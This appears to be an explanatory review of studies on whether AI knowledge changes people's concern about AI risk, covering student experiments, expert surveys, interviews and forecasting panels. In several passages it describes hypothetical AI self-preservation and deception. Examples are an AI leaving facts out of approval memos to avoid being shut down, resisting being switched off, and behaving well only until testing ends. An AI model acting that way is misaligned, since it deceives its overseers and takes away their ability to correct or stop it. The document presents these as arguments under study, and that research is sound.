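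The students later played 20 hands against a dealer, with a sheet of useful hints beside them. Stone and colleagues estimated the influence of confidence and knowledge separately. The more students' confidence exceeded what their knowledge justified, the better they expected to do (a correlation of 0.30), the less anxious they felt (−0.35) and the less they used the hints (−0.23). They also bet slightly more, but this result was not significant (0.13, p = 0.17).

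A second study manipulated the confidence of 115 students. One group received feedback on how often their confident answers had been wrong. The other received a graph of the odds of various outcomes, which looked helpful but was hard to use to make better decisions. Neither treatment changed the number of questions students answered correctly. The more confident group then bet an average of $67 per hand, compared with $57 in the other group (in play money, with small cash prizes for a few students). The more confident students were also less anxious and consulted the hints less, even though students who consulted them more played better.

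The evidence is modest, even though it comes from an experiment. Stone and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, the difference in bets would have a p-value of about 0.08, and only the difference in how well students expected to do would be significant. The feedback lowered confidence from 78 to 72 percent, while the graph raised it by only one point. The experiment therefore gives more support to the idea that lowering people's confidence makes them more careful than to the idea that useless information makes them reckless.

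Some of this may carry over to AI. A developer who overestimates her understanding of a model might test it less or ignore a colleague's warning, much as the confident players ignored the hints. Stone and colleagues warn that education can cause this if it raises confidence faster than knowledge. For example, participants in the free online course that Kasinidou and colleagues evaluated rated their own AI literacy higher at the end, but these ratings don't measure how much they had learned.

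However, people who are confident in their knowledge sometimes see more risk. Stone and colleagues discuss earlier research on genetically modified food, in which feeling well informed went with seeing less physical risk only among people who actually were well informed. Among those who knew little, it went with seeing more risk, perhaps because they had picked up mostly negative media reports. Similarly, in a study of waterpipe smoking, people who believed they knew more about it saw more danger in continuing to smoke.

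Stone and colleagues suggest that confidence reduces perceived risk when people think they can use their knowledge to get a better result. A blackjack player can use knowledge to decide when to take another card, and a programmer can use it to check a model's code before using the code. But the programmer cannot stop criminals from misusing AI. If Stone and colleagues are right, technical confidence should lower programmers' concern about errors in their own projects much more than their concern about AI in society. It might even make them more concerned about AI in society if they know how easy such misuse is.

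### When people who know less are keener on AI

The popular belief also suggests that people who understand AI will be more comfortable using it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) surveyed four groups, including business students and LinkedIn users, and found that between 64 and 74 percent of each group expected people who know more about AI to want to use it more. Most of the seven studies they then ran suggested the opposite, that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it.

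In one study, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI. They then read a sample of ChatGPT's writing and rated how much they would use such a tool for four assignments, such as a poem about falling in love in Venice. The scale ran from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in the AI's text unchanged). Each extra correct answer on the test was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, so a student with 20 correct answers would give a rating about half a point lower than a student with 10.

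Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a language model works may assume that writing a love poem requires feelings, so a machine that writes one seems magical, and the awe makes them want to use it. Someone who knows that the model has learned patterns from a vast amount of text is less impressed. The knowledge deficit model would predict the opposite, that understanding makes people more favourable.

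If people with lower test scores are keener on AI because it seems magical to them, the effect should disappear for tasks that nobody considers distinctively human. Tully and colleagues tested this by asking 1,006 people whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do various tasks. People with lower scores were keener on AI for tasks that seem to require human qualities such as emotion or humour, but those with higher scores were keener on it for tasks that depend on qualities machines also have, such as logic.

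Careless answers could produce a similar pattern. People who rush through a survey do badly on a knowledge test and may choose ratings near the middle of the scale. They would look unusually keen on AI where most people prefer a human, and unusually reluctant where most people prefer AI. In the study of undergraduates, 41.9 percent failed an attention check. The result remained significant when Tully and colleagues excluded those students, which counts against this explanation, at least in that study.

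Another of their studies is especially relevant because it measured both willingness to use AI and fear of it in the same 1,000 people. The correlations in this table are calculated from the published test statistics.

| Attitude | Correlation with tested AI literacy |
|---|---|
| Interest in using AI | −0.07 |
| Seeing AI as magical | −0.21 |
| Feeling awe at AI | −0.21 |
| Believing AI is capable | 0.15 |
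| Fearing AI's impact on humanity | −0.11 |

People who knew less about AI were slightly more interested in using it and also more afraid of what it would do to humanity. This can happen because knowledge reduces fear, which should make people more willing to use AI, but also reduces the sense that AI is magical, which makes them less willing. When Tully and colleagues held fear and beliefs about AI's capability constant, the link between low AI literacy and interest in using AI became stronger.

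People who knew more about AI were less afraid of it, which supports part of the popular belief. But the correlation was −0.11, so knowledge accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in fear. The reported measures also don't show whether better-informed people were less afraid because they thought AI was controllable.

These findings also weaken Yu, Carroll and Bentley's inference that technical students' willingness to adopt AI reflects confidence and control. People can be willing to adopt AI because they are in awe of a machine they do not understand, which is almost the opposite of feeling in control of it.

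### Knowledge and trust in medical AI

People who say they know a lot about AI may be more suspicious of it in medicine. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025) reports a June 2024 experiment that asked 1,762 Americans to imagine having moderate symptoms and considering a visit to a doctor of average experience. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned descriptions, which said that the doctor used AI such as ChatGPT extensively, moderately or not at all, or did not mention AI.

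On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to see the doctor averaged 0.63 when the doctor did not use AI, 0.50 when the description did not mention AI, 0.34 for moderate use, and about 0.30 for extensive use. Trust in the doctor, as a person and as a professional, also fell when the doctor used AI. The gap was similar for men and women, for Republicans and Democrats, and across age groups and levels of education.

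Chen and Cui found that the gap between doctors with and without AI was largest among people who reported the most knowledge of AI. This trend is only suggestive, because it was not significant (p = 0.08) and came from an exploratory analysis. People who often used AI had a clearly smaller gap (p < 0.001), even though those who reported more knowledge also tended to use AI more (correlation 0.61). Chen and Cui analysed knowledge and use separately. Analysing them together might well have shown a clearer effect of knowledge, because frequent use partly hides it.

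Chen and Cui offer several explanations. People who know more may be aware that ChatGPT invents facts and that its makers did not design it for diagnosis. But the survey did not test what they knew, so they may instead be very confident in mistaken beliefs about its weaknesses. Overconfidence would then make them more worried about AI, because they would be too sure that a machine does badly, unlike the blackjack players, who were too sure of their own ability to play well.

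Neither explanation is about a patient's control over AI. A patient who distrusts a doctor for using ChatGPT may think that the software is unreliable, that the doctor will not check its answers, or that a good doctor would not need it. A computer scientist might be confident she could catch ChatGPT's mistakes in her own field but still not want her doctor to rely on it.

### Why the results differ

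In *A double-edged impact of AI literacy on consumers' willingness*, Na, Liu and Yan (2026) used a mediation analysis to try to explain the conflicting findings. They surveyed 441 consumers about chatbots for everyday conversation and about medical AI. People with higher AI literacy were more willing to use both, whereas Tully and colleagues usually found the opposite.

For chatbots, literacy appeared to have two opposing effects on willingness to use them. More literate people saw more social good in AI, which made them more willing (an indirect effect of 0.32), while the indirect effect through perceived risk was negative but tiny (−0.03). For medical AI, the effect through risk was larger (−0.08) and the effect through social good was not significant. This fits the idea that literate people are more aware of AI's risks and give them more weight when their health is at stake. More literate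 consumers in the survey were still more willing overall to use medical AI, so something other than these two routes must have raised their willingness.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different kinds of knowledge. Tully and colleagues tested what people knew, while Chen and Cui asked people how much they thought they knew. Na and colleagues define AI literacy as the ability to understand, apply and critically evaluate AI. People who can already apply AI well have an obvious reason to use it, so a measure that includes practical skill will tend to show that literate people are more willing to use AI. The diagnosis experiment fits this explanation, because frequent users were the least put off by a doctor who used AI.

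The distinction between tested and self-rated knowledge does not explain all the differences in results, though. People with high test scores were less enthusiastic about AI in most of Tully and colleagues' studies, and so were people with high self-ratings in Chen and Cui's research. If awe makes uninformed people keen on AI that seems human, the effect should also have been strong for the conversational chatbots in Na and colleagues' survey, but there the more AI-literate people were keener. The samples and questions differ too much across these studies to say which result would hold among computing students.

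Results also depend on whether researchers ask about use or harm, and people who see more risk don't necessarily see less benefit. In *Knowledge, Attitude, Benefits, Risks, Barriers, Professional Impact, and Preparedness of Nursing Students*, Alrasheeday, ALhawsawi and colleagues (2026) found that among 320 Saudi nursing students, those who knew more about AI saw slightly more benefits (a correlation of 0.22) and slightly more risks (0.15). This is weak evidence, because the questionnaire often gave points for answering "yes", so students who tend to say yes would have scored higher on knowledge, benefits and risks.

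*Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026) drew on interviews with a representative sample of 10,294 Chinese adults. People who generally trusted automated technology saw both more benefits and more risks in AI. In some contexts, those who saw more risk were also more willing to adopt it. A computing student who uses AI every day may therefore be just as worried about it as someone who avoids it.

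Ding and colleagues suggest that people may accept a risky technology because they expect the government to protect them, especially where the state leads AI regulation and has the public's trust. These people would see AI as controllable by society rather than by themselves or engineers. A computing degree would give them little reason to believe this, since students learn how to repair a program but usually learn much less about whether regulators can make a company repair one.

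## Technical skill and familiarity with AI safety arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts what they believed about AI risk and how well they knew the ideas behind it. Field concluded that some of the experts' scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with it. If most AI researchers who dismiss catastrophic risk have never studied the arguments for it, their lack of concern is weak evidence that the risk is small.

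### Field's survey of AI experts

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 percent took part. Most of those invited had written papers for the NeurIPS conference. Field also invited about 100 PhD students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Participants needed graduate-level training or a year of professional experience in machine learning.

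Field gives the participants' occupations as 66.3 percent academics, 16.3 percent industry, 9.3 percent AI safety and 8.1 percent other. These percentages fit a total of 86 people, so about 25 of the 111 participants probably didn't state an occupation. That would make 57 academics, 14 people in industry and eight safety researchers. The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, so apparently only seven of them answered the questions about AI risk.

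Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. Several refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives the share of all participants who agreed with each statement, followed by the average rating in each group.

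| Statement | Agreed | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have a welfare that matters morally | 57% | 3.29 | 3.21 | 4.29 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
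| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

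The statement about turning AIs off is the most direct measure of perceived controllability in any of these studies. Only 35 percent agreed with it. Academics (2.93) and people in industry (2.71) averaged slightly below the neutral 3, so neither group was confident on the whole that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. The small difference between them could easily be due to chance. The seven safety researchers averaged 1.29, so their ratings add up to 9. At least five of them must have chosen 1, and none can have chosen higher than 3, which means none agreed.

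The word "always" makes the statement easy to reject, even for an engineer who thinks turning an AI off would nearly always work. It is also unclear who "we" are. An engineer who doesn't expect the AI itself to resist might still disagree because a company could refuse to switch off a profitable product, or because criminals could run a copy of the model on their own computers.

### Two clusters of belief

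Field describes two outlooks among the experts. Experts who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that humans can turn them off, and that others overstate catastrophic risk. They also tend to know less about AI safety research and to want AGI sooner. Experts who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation, and think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. They tend to know more about AI safety research and are more likely to work in it.

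Beliefs about the off switch differed most between people who wanted AGI at different speeds. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it built rated it 1.8. Confidence in the off switch may make people more willing to build AGI quickly. Or people who are eager for AGI may persuade themselves that it will be easy to stop.

The two clusters group beliefs rather than people. Field picked the five statements with the strongest correlations and linked any two whose correlation was at least 0.25. With a correlation of that size, many people could still hold mixed views. Since 43 percent thought people overstate catastrophic risk and 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about it, at least 20 percent must have held both views, one from each cluster. These views are compatible, because a researcher can find talk of extinction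 exaggerated and still want someone to work on preventing it.

Academics, people in industry and safety researchers also rated the statement about self-preservation fairly similarly, although that belief is central to the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. Many academics seem to expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself without concluding that it will be impossible to turn off.

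### Familiarity with safety concepts

Field asked participants how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

Two of the safety concepts directly concern control. The first is instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Suppose a company tells a very capable AI to increase the company's profits. The AI cannot do this if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to stay on even though nobody told it to value its own survival. The same reasoning applies to almost any other main goal, and to other subgoals such as acquiring money or computing power. If this reasoning is right, an advanced AI may be hard to turn off when people most want to do so.

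Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than the people who check them. For example, an engineer who can't read a million lines of AI-written code might have a second AI look for mistakes and show her the most suspicious passages. She would then need some reason to trust the second AI.

| Concept | Never heard of it or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
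|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem (making AI reliably pursue human values and interests) | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 8% |

Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21 percent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. That is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16 percent must have known a little about it, so at least 37 percent had heard of it. The true share is probably higher, because the 63 percent in the table includes people who had heard the term but knew nothing else about it.

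Experts can also hold an idea without knowing the term for it. Fifty-one percent of the experts agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, more than twice the share who knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. People who work on one part of AI often don't know the vocabulary of another, and many of the experts were unfamiliar with specialised machine learning concepts too. For example, 41% had never heard of Markov random fields, a way of modelling how variables depend on one another, or had only heard the name.

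Experts who knew the safety concepts were less confident that AI can be controlled. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Experts who knew instrumental convergence were less likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals (29 percent, compared with 41 percent of the others), but chance could easily produce a gap of that size in a survey this small.

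The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with the machine learning concepts. This gives a little support to the popular belief that technical knowledge makes people calmer. The difference may come mostly from the safety researchers, who were very concerned and knew somewhat less about machine learning than the others.

### Whether unfamiliarity causes scepticism

Field concludes that the link between unfamiliarity and low concern is strong, but the figures suggest it is weak. Self-reported familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risk, which means the two measures share about 5 percent of their variation (0.23²). With 111 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.40 to −0.05.

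The seven safety researchers may also account for much of the gap in beliefs about the off switch. If all 111 participants answered, about 26 knew the term "scalable oversight," and four of those (15 percent) agreed with the statement about the off switch. The safety researchers probably all knew the term, and none of them agreed. Without them, four of the 19 people who knew the term agreed (21 percent), compared with 41 percent of those who didn't know it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in ten.

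These seven also make it hard to tell cause from effect. Most came from a fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, and people who consider the risk small rarely apply. They presumably learned some of the vocabulary because they were already worried. The same may be true of academics who read about AI safety in their spare time.

A third possibility is that beliefs about AI's future affect both familiarity and concern. Gates (2022) interviewed 97 AI researchers and concluded in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that believing AGI will happen is close to a prerequisite for worrying about AI risk. A researcher who thinks AGI is impossible has little reason to fear it or to read about how to control it. Unfamiliarity and scepticism would then be linked in Field's survey even if reading the literature changed nobody's mind.

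Field points out that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer the survey, and sceptics less likely. If experts who knew the arguments well but rejected them ignored the email, the survey would overstate the link between familiarity and concern. Field separated academics, industry and safety researchers partly to reduce this problem, but interested academics may still have replied more often than uninterested ones.

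### Tests of exposure to the arguments

A better test of whether familiarity changes beliefs is to give people the arguments and see whether their beliefs change, which Field did in the same survey. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the nine statements again. One text, by the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell, made the case for worrying about alignment. Another was an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on the dangers of new technologies, mostly ones other than AI. The third was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future. The fourth, used for comparison, was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't discuss AGI or extinction.

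Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no clear effect and no clear difference between the texts. Readers rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Field sees the lack of a clear change in concern as a sign that experts hold firm worldviews and may be defensive about them.

The experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 participants continued past the reading, so about 22 people read each text. If changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the average changes in two groups of 22 would have to differ by about 0.6 points to give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few people change their minds that much after reading for five minutes. The texts were also a poor substitute for the familiarity that Field measured, since someone who has read one excerpt by Russell still knows very little about scalable oversight.

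A longer event in March 2026 produced larger changes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. Kestin and Soares wrote the study.

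About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered an anonymous survey both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and the average of the midpoints rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change (percentage points) |
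|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the arguments before. The pattern fits the idea that unfamiliar arguments change minds, because people who already knew the arguments had less to learn. But the ten self-described experts are too few to show that the event made experts less worried. Eight of them didn't change their answer, and it takes only two people each moving down by one range to produce the average fall of 4 points.

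Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing. They suppose that this idea would appeal to people who had thought deeply about how AI systems work. However, survey respondents reported how much they had heard or read about the arguments for existential risk, not whether they could build AI.

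The study also had no control group. People at a Harvard book talk on another subject might have changed a few of their answers too, if only because they had an hour to reconsider a difficult question. The audience had just heard a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone, and some may have felt pressure to give a higher number even though the survey was anonymous. Nobody followed up with them, so the change may have faded within days. Soares gave the talk and helped write the study, so he had an interest in the result.

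Another problem is that Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds may have felt that they had known little beforehand, while those who hadn't may have felt that they already knew the arguments. This would make familiarity look more closely related to the change in estimates than it was.

Before the talk, 93 percent of attendees agreed with the CAIS statement, a much higher share than among the Harvard undergraduates or the voters in the 2023 poll. At that point, attendees who knew the arguments well gave estimates similar to those of attendees who knew little. Afterward, those who knew the arguments better gave lower estimates than the newcomers (a correlation of −0.25). Among AI experts, however, Field found that greater familiarity went with more concern. The results may differ because newcomers who attend a talk about a book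 on human extinction are probably more worried than most people who know little about AI safety.

People with little earlier familiarity also became more confident in their own estimates, by an average of 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 points for everyone. Confidence rose along with perceived risk. Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a sign that people had gained clarity. But they didn't test what people had learned, and an hour with a persuasive speaker could increase confidence faster than knowledge.

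### Why some AI researchers reject the arguments

Gates's interviews show in more detail what researchers think when they hear the arguments. Gates conducted them in February and March 2022, about eight months before the release of ChatGPT. According to *Interviews*, the project's overview page, 92 of the 97 researchers were chosen through a random selection of papers submitted to two major machine learning conferences, and the other five through outside recommendations. Seventy-six percent had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment.

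In each conversation, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was a version of instrumental convergence. Gates asked the researcher to imagine an AI that runs a company and needs humans to approve each of its plans after reading a one-page memo. The AI notices that people shut it down when the memo contains certain facts, so it leaves them out. This makes it more likely to reach its goal, although nobody programmed it to protect itself.

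The researchers were divided on both arguments. Those who rejected the first often said that normal AI development would solve the problem, that engineers would test systems before releasing them, or that nobody would give an AI such a badly designed goal. Others argued that humans don't reliably do what others want, or that AI need not match human intentions perfectly to be safe. The most common objections to the second argument were that developers would design the AI's goal to avoid the problem and that humans or other AIs would supervise it.

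Several of these objections express confidence that engineers can keep AI under control, an attitude popularly attributed to technical people. This is some of the best evidence that at least some AI researchers hold that attitude. But Gates didn't interview people outside AI, who might have given the same answers. Other researchers were unworried for different reasons. The most common reason for thinking that humanity would never develop AGI was not being able to see it emerging from current progress. Seventeen researchers were more worried about people misusing AI, and 11 thought that other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

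Gates found that researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were "weakly but fairly robustly" more likely to accept the arguments, which matches Field's result in direction and size. Acceptance was also more common at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 researchers), and researchers who accepted both arguments had more heavily cited work on average. Gates didn't correct for multiple comparisons, so some of these links may be due to chance. Still, they don't support the idea that more accomplished AI researchers are less worried about AI risk.

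In a follow-up five to six months later, 51 percent of those who replied said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. This suggests that discussing the arguments at length affects researchers more than reading a short text. However, the answers don't show in which direction their beliefs changed. Some may have become more sceptical after working out where they disagreed.

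The interviewer may also have influenced the answers. Gates belongs to the AI alignment community, and writes in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) that the relationship between interviewer and interviewee affects how openly they talk. A researcher talking to a friendly, well-informed stranger may be more willing to call an argument valid than one filling in a questionnaire. On the same page, a reader objected that many AI researchers know the arguments well and have nuanced views about them. Gates replied that this was true of the five interviewees chosen individually, but that most of the others had not thought much about the distant future.

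Sceptics accused of not knowing the AI safety literature can answer more broadly that knowing a literature is not evidence that it is right. Most people who can explain homeopathy's technical terms believe in it, because few others take the trouble to learn them. If AI safety research rested on a mistake, the people who knew it best might still be the most worried, because those who noticed the mistake early would have stopped reading.

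Some people know the arguments very well and remain fairly optimistic, so unfamiliarity can't explain their views. The Alignment Newsletter, which summarises research on AI safety, describes conversations with four researchers, including the newsletter's own writer, who expected the problem to be solved "by default". They were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk and thought sudden jumps in AI's abilities unlikely. In a draft essay for The Roots of Progress, a website about technological progress, the writer explains how instrumental convergence undermines the idea that people can simply shut AI down, and then argues against being too concerned about it.

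Engineers can also reject the arguments for technical reasons. They may accept that staying switched on would help an AI achieve most goals and still doubt that any AI will resist being switched off. To resist, an AI would need to pursue goals over a long time and outwit its supervisors before they noticed anything wrong. One of Field's respondents wrote that current language models "are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another thought that neural networks could never produce AGI. A third complained that the text they had read extrapolated "naively from a graph", and compared this to assuming that transistors will keep shrinking forever.

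Field published only a selection of these comments, so they don't show how common each objection was. Not all the comments were sceptical. One respondent, asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, named the belief that people can turn off AIs that behave badly.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as evidence. Field cites the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who contrasts an engineering approach to AI risk with a philosophical one. The engineering approach starts from problems in existing systems and expects some of them to get worse, while the philosophical approach reasons about very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments that would be implausible for today's AI. Someone trained in the engineering approach may find the memo story unconvincing however often they hear it, because it describes a machine nobody has tested.

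Defenders of AI safety arguments can reply that experience with existing systems is a poor guide to whether future AI can be controlled. Testing before release works well for faults that show up in tests, but an AI that had a goal and understood that it would be shut down for misbehaving would have a reason to behave well until the tests were over. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom Field quotes, adds that knowing one branch of AI doesn't make someone an expert in AI safety, just as a software developer is not necessarily an expert in cybersecurity. This is a reason to examine what engineers say about control instead of deferring to their expertise, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

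Some of the sceptics' technical objections have also become less convincing. In 2022, 32 percent of the researchers who told Gates that AGI would happen expected it within 50 years. By March 2026, as Kestin and Soares note, AI was good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted, and AI systems were increasingly working on their own as agents. The claim that language models can't act as agents is now harder to defend than it was when they mostly answered questions.

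Technical knowledge can even lead someone to accept the arguments without having read any AI safety research. In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), one of Gates's anonymised transcripts, a computational neuroscientist had never heard of AI alignment but said "I completely agree" with the argument that AI will fail to do exactly what its designers intended. The researcher drew on ordinary machine learning, saying that nobody understands what neural networks are doing and that tiny changes to an image can make them give bizarre answers. The researcher thought that whether an AI resisted shutdown would depend largely on the goal people gave it, but expected simple goals to have harmful consequences in large, complex systems.

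Yet this researcher wasn't very worried. They thought general AI was at least 50 years away, and that climate change, pandemics and nuclear war were much more likely to cause society to collapse. According to the transcript, they would become more concerned if there were strong evidence that general AI was close. Someone with the same views could therefore be far more worried about AI today than in 2022 without having learned anything new about AI safety.

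## What AI researchers expect, and how accurate experts have been

Most experts who put numbers on catastrophic risk give AI a small but serious chance of causing disaster, and their estimates depend heavily on how fast they assume AI will improve. The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the survey round from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panel members estimated the probability that AI would cause a global catastrophe, defined as more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by its end. They gave one estimate for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another for rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

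| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and push governments to impose safeguards, which is a disagreement about society's ability to control AI.

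The panel also estimated the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62 percent and the median member of the public at 35 percent, so the experts were more worried on this question. The experts most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors in critical infrastructure, and people who expect AI to run power grids soon have more reason to expect it to cause a blackout.

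The panel has not produced a clear figure for how likely the experts think rapid progress is. An early report gave 23 percent, but readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected that the experts had never stated that probability. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI most resembled the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its wording.

LEAP's experts are also a broader group than AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and 157 were economists and think-tank staff. Many in the last group may know a great deal about AI policy without having technical expertise.

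Another expert panel gave much higher figures, mainly because it defined catastrophe more broadly. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Assuming organisations and governments add no new safeguards, the experts on average put the probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms, whereas LEAP's definition requires more than 800 million deaths.

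The MIT panel also estimated the risks if organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The panel's estimates of the probability of catastrophe fell, but they stayed above 10 percent for five kinds of risk, including weapons and cyberattacks. This comes closer than anything in the student surveys to measuring how much people think society can control the risks, and it suggests that the experts had only partial confidence in such efforts.

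### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), the best-known survey of AI researchers, is older. It surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023, all of whom had recently published at six leading AI venues. Katja Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, repeated the survey in 2024, but the results had not appeared a year later.

Each participant answered one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly all also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

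| What the participants gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence has extremely bad effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

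The gap between the median and the mean reflects deep disagreement. Suppose five researchers give probabilities of 0, 1, 5, 20 and 55 percent. The median is the middle answer, 5 percent, and the mean is 16.2 percent. If the most worried researcher raised their answer from 55 to 95 percent, the median would stay at 5 percent and the mean would rise to about 24 percent. In the real survey, too, a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean far above the median. Many AI researchers put the chance of extinction near zero and many others put it at 20 percent or more, so the 5 percent median is a poor summary of what they think.

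Researchers asked about extinction through loss of control gave a higher probability, on average, than those asked about extinction from AI in general. This is odd because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the first outcome cannot be more likely than the second. The difference of 3.2 points has a standard error of about 1.2, so it is probably not due to chance. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. In any case, many of these researchers evidently did not assume that people would be able to control advanced AI.

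Wording affected the dates even more. Asked about two achievements that sound almost identical, researchers on average gave even odds that AI could do all human tasks by 2047 and even odds that it could do all human occupations by 2116.

Many participants in Grace and colleagues' survey were both optimistic and concerned. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Fifty-seven percent thought that making advanced systems do what people want, instead of exactly what they ask for, would be harder than other problems in AI. Yet 55 percent believed that people's concerns about AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Many researchers thus share the popular belief that knowledge reduces concern, although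 their own estimates of the risk reflect considerable concern.

In the journal version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that seniority had little effect on the probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes. Those who had thought more about AI's risks gave higher probabilities, which fits Field's finding that familiarity with AI safety is associated with concern.

### Objections to the survey

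Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not all researchers believe. Dietterich also doubted that respondents had analysed the risk carefully, and they were not asked to back up their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

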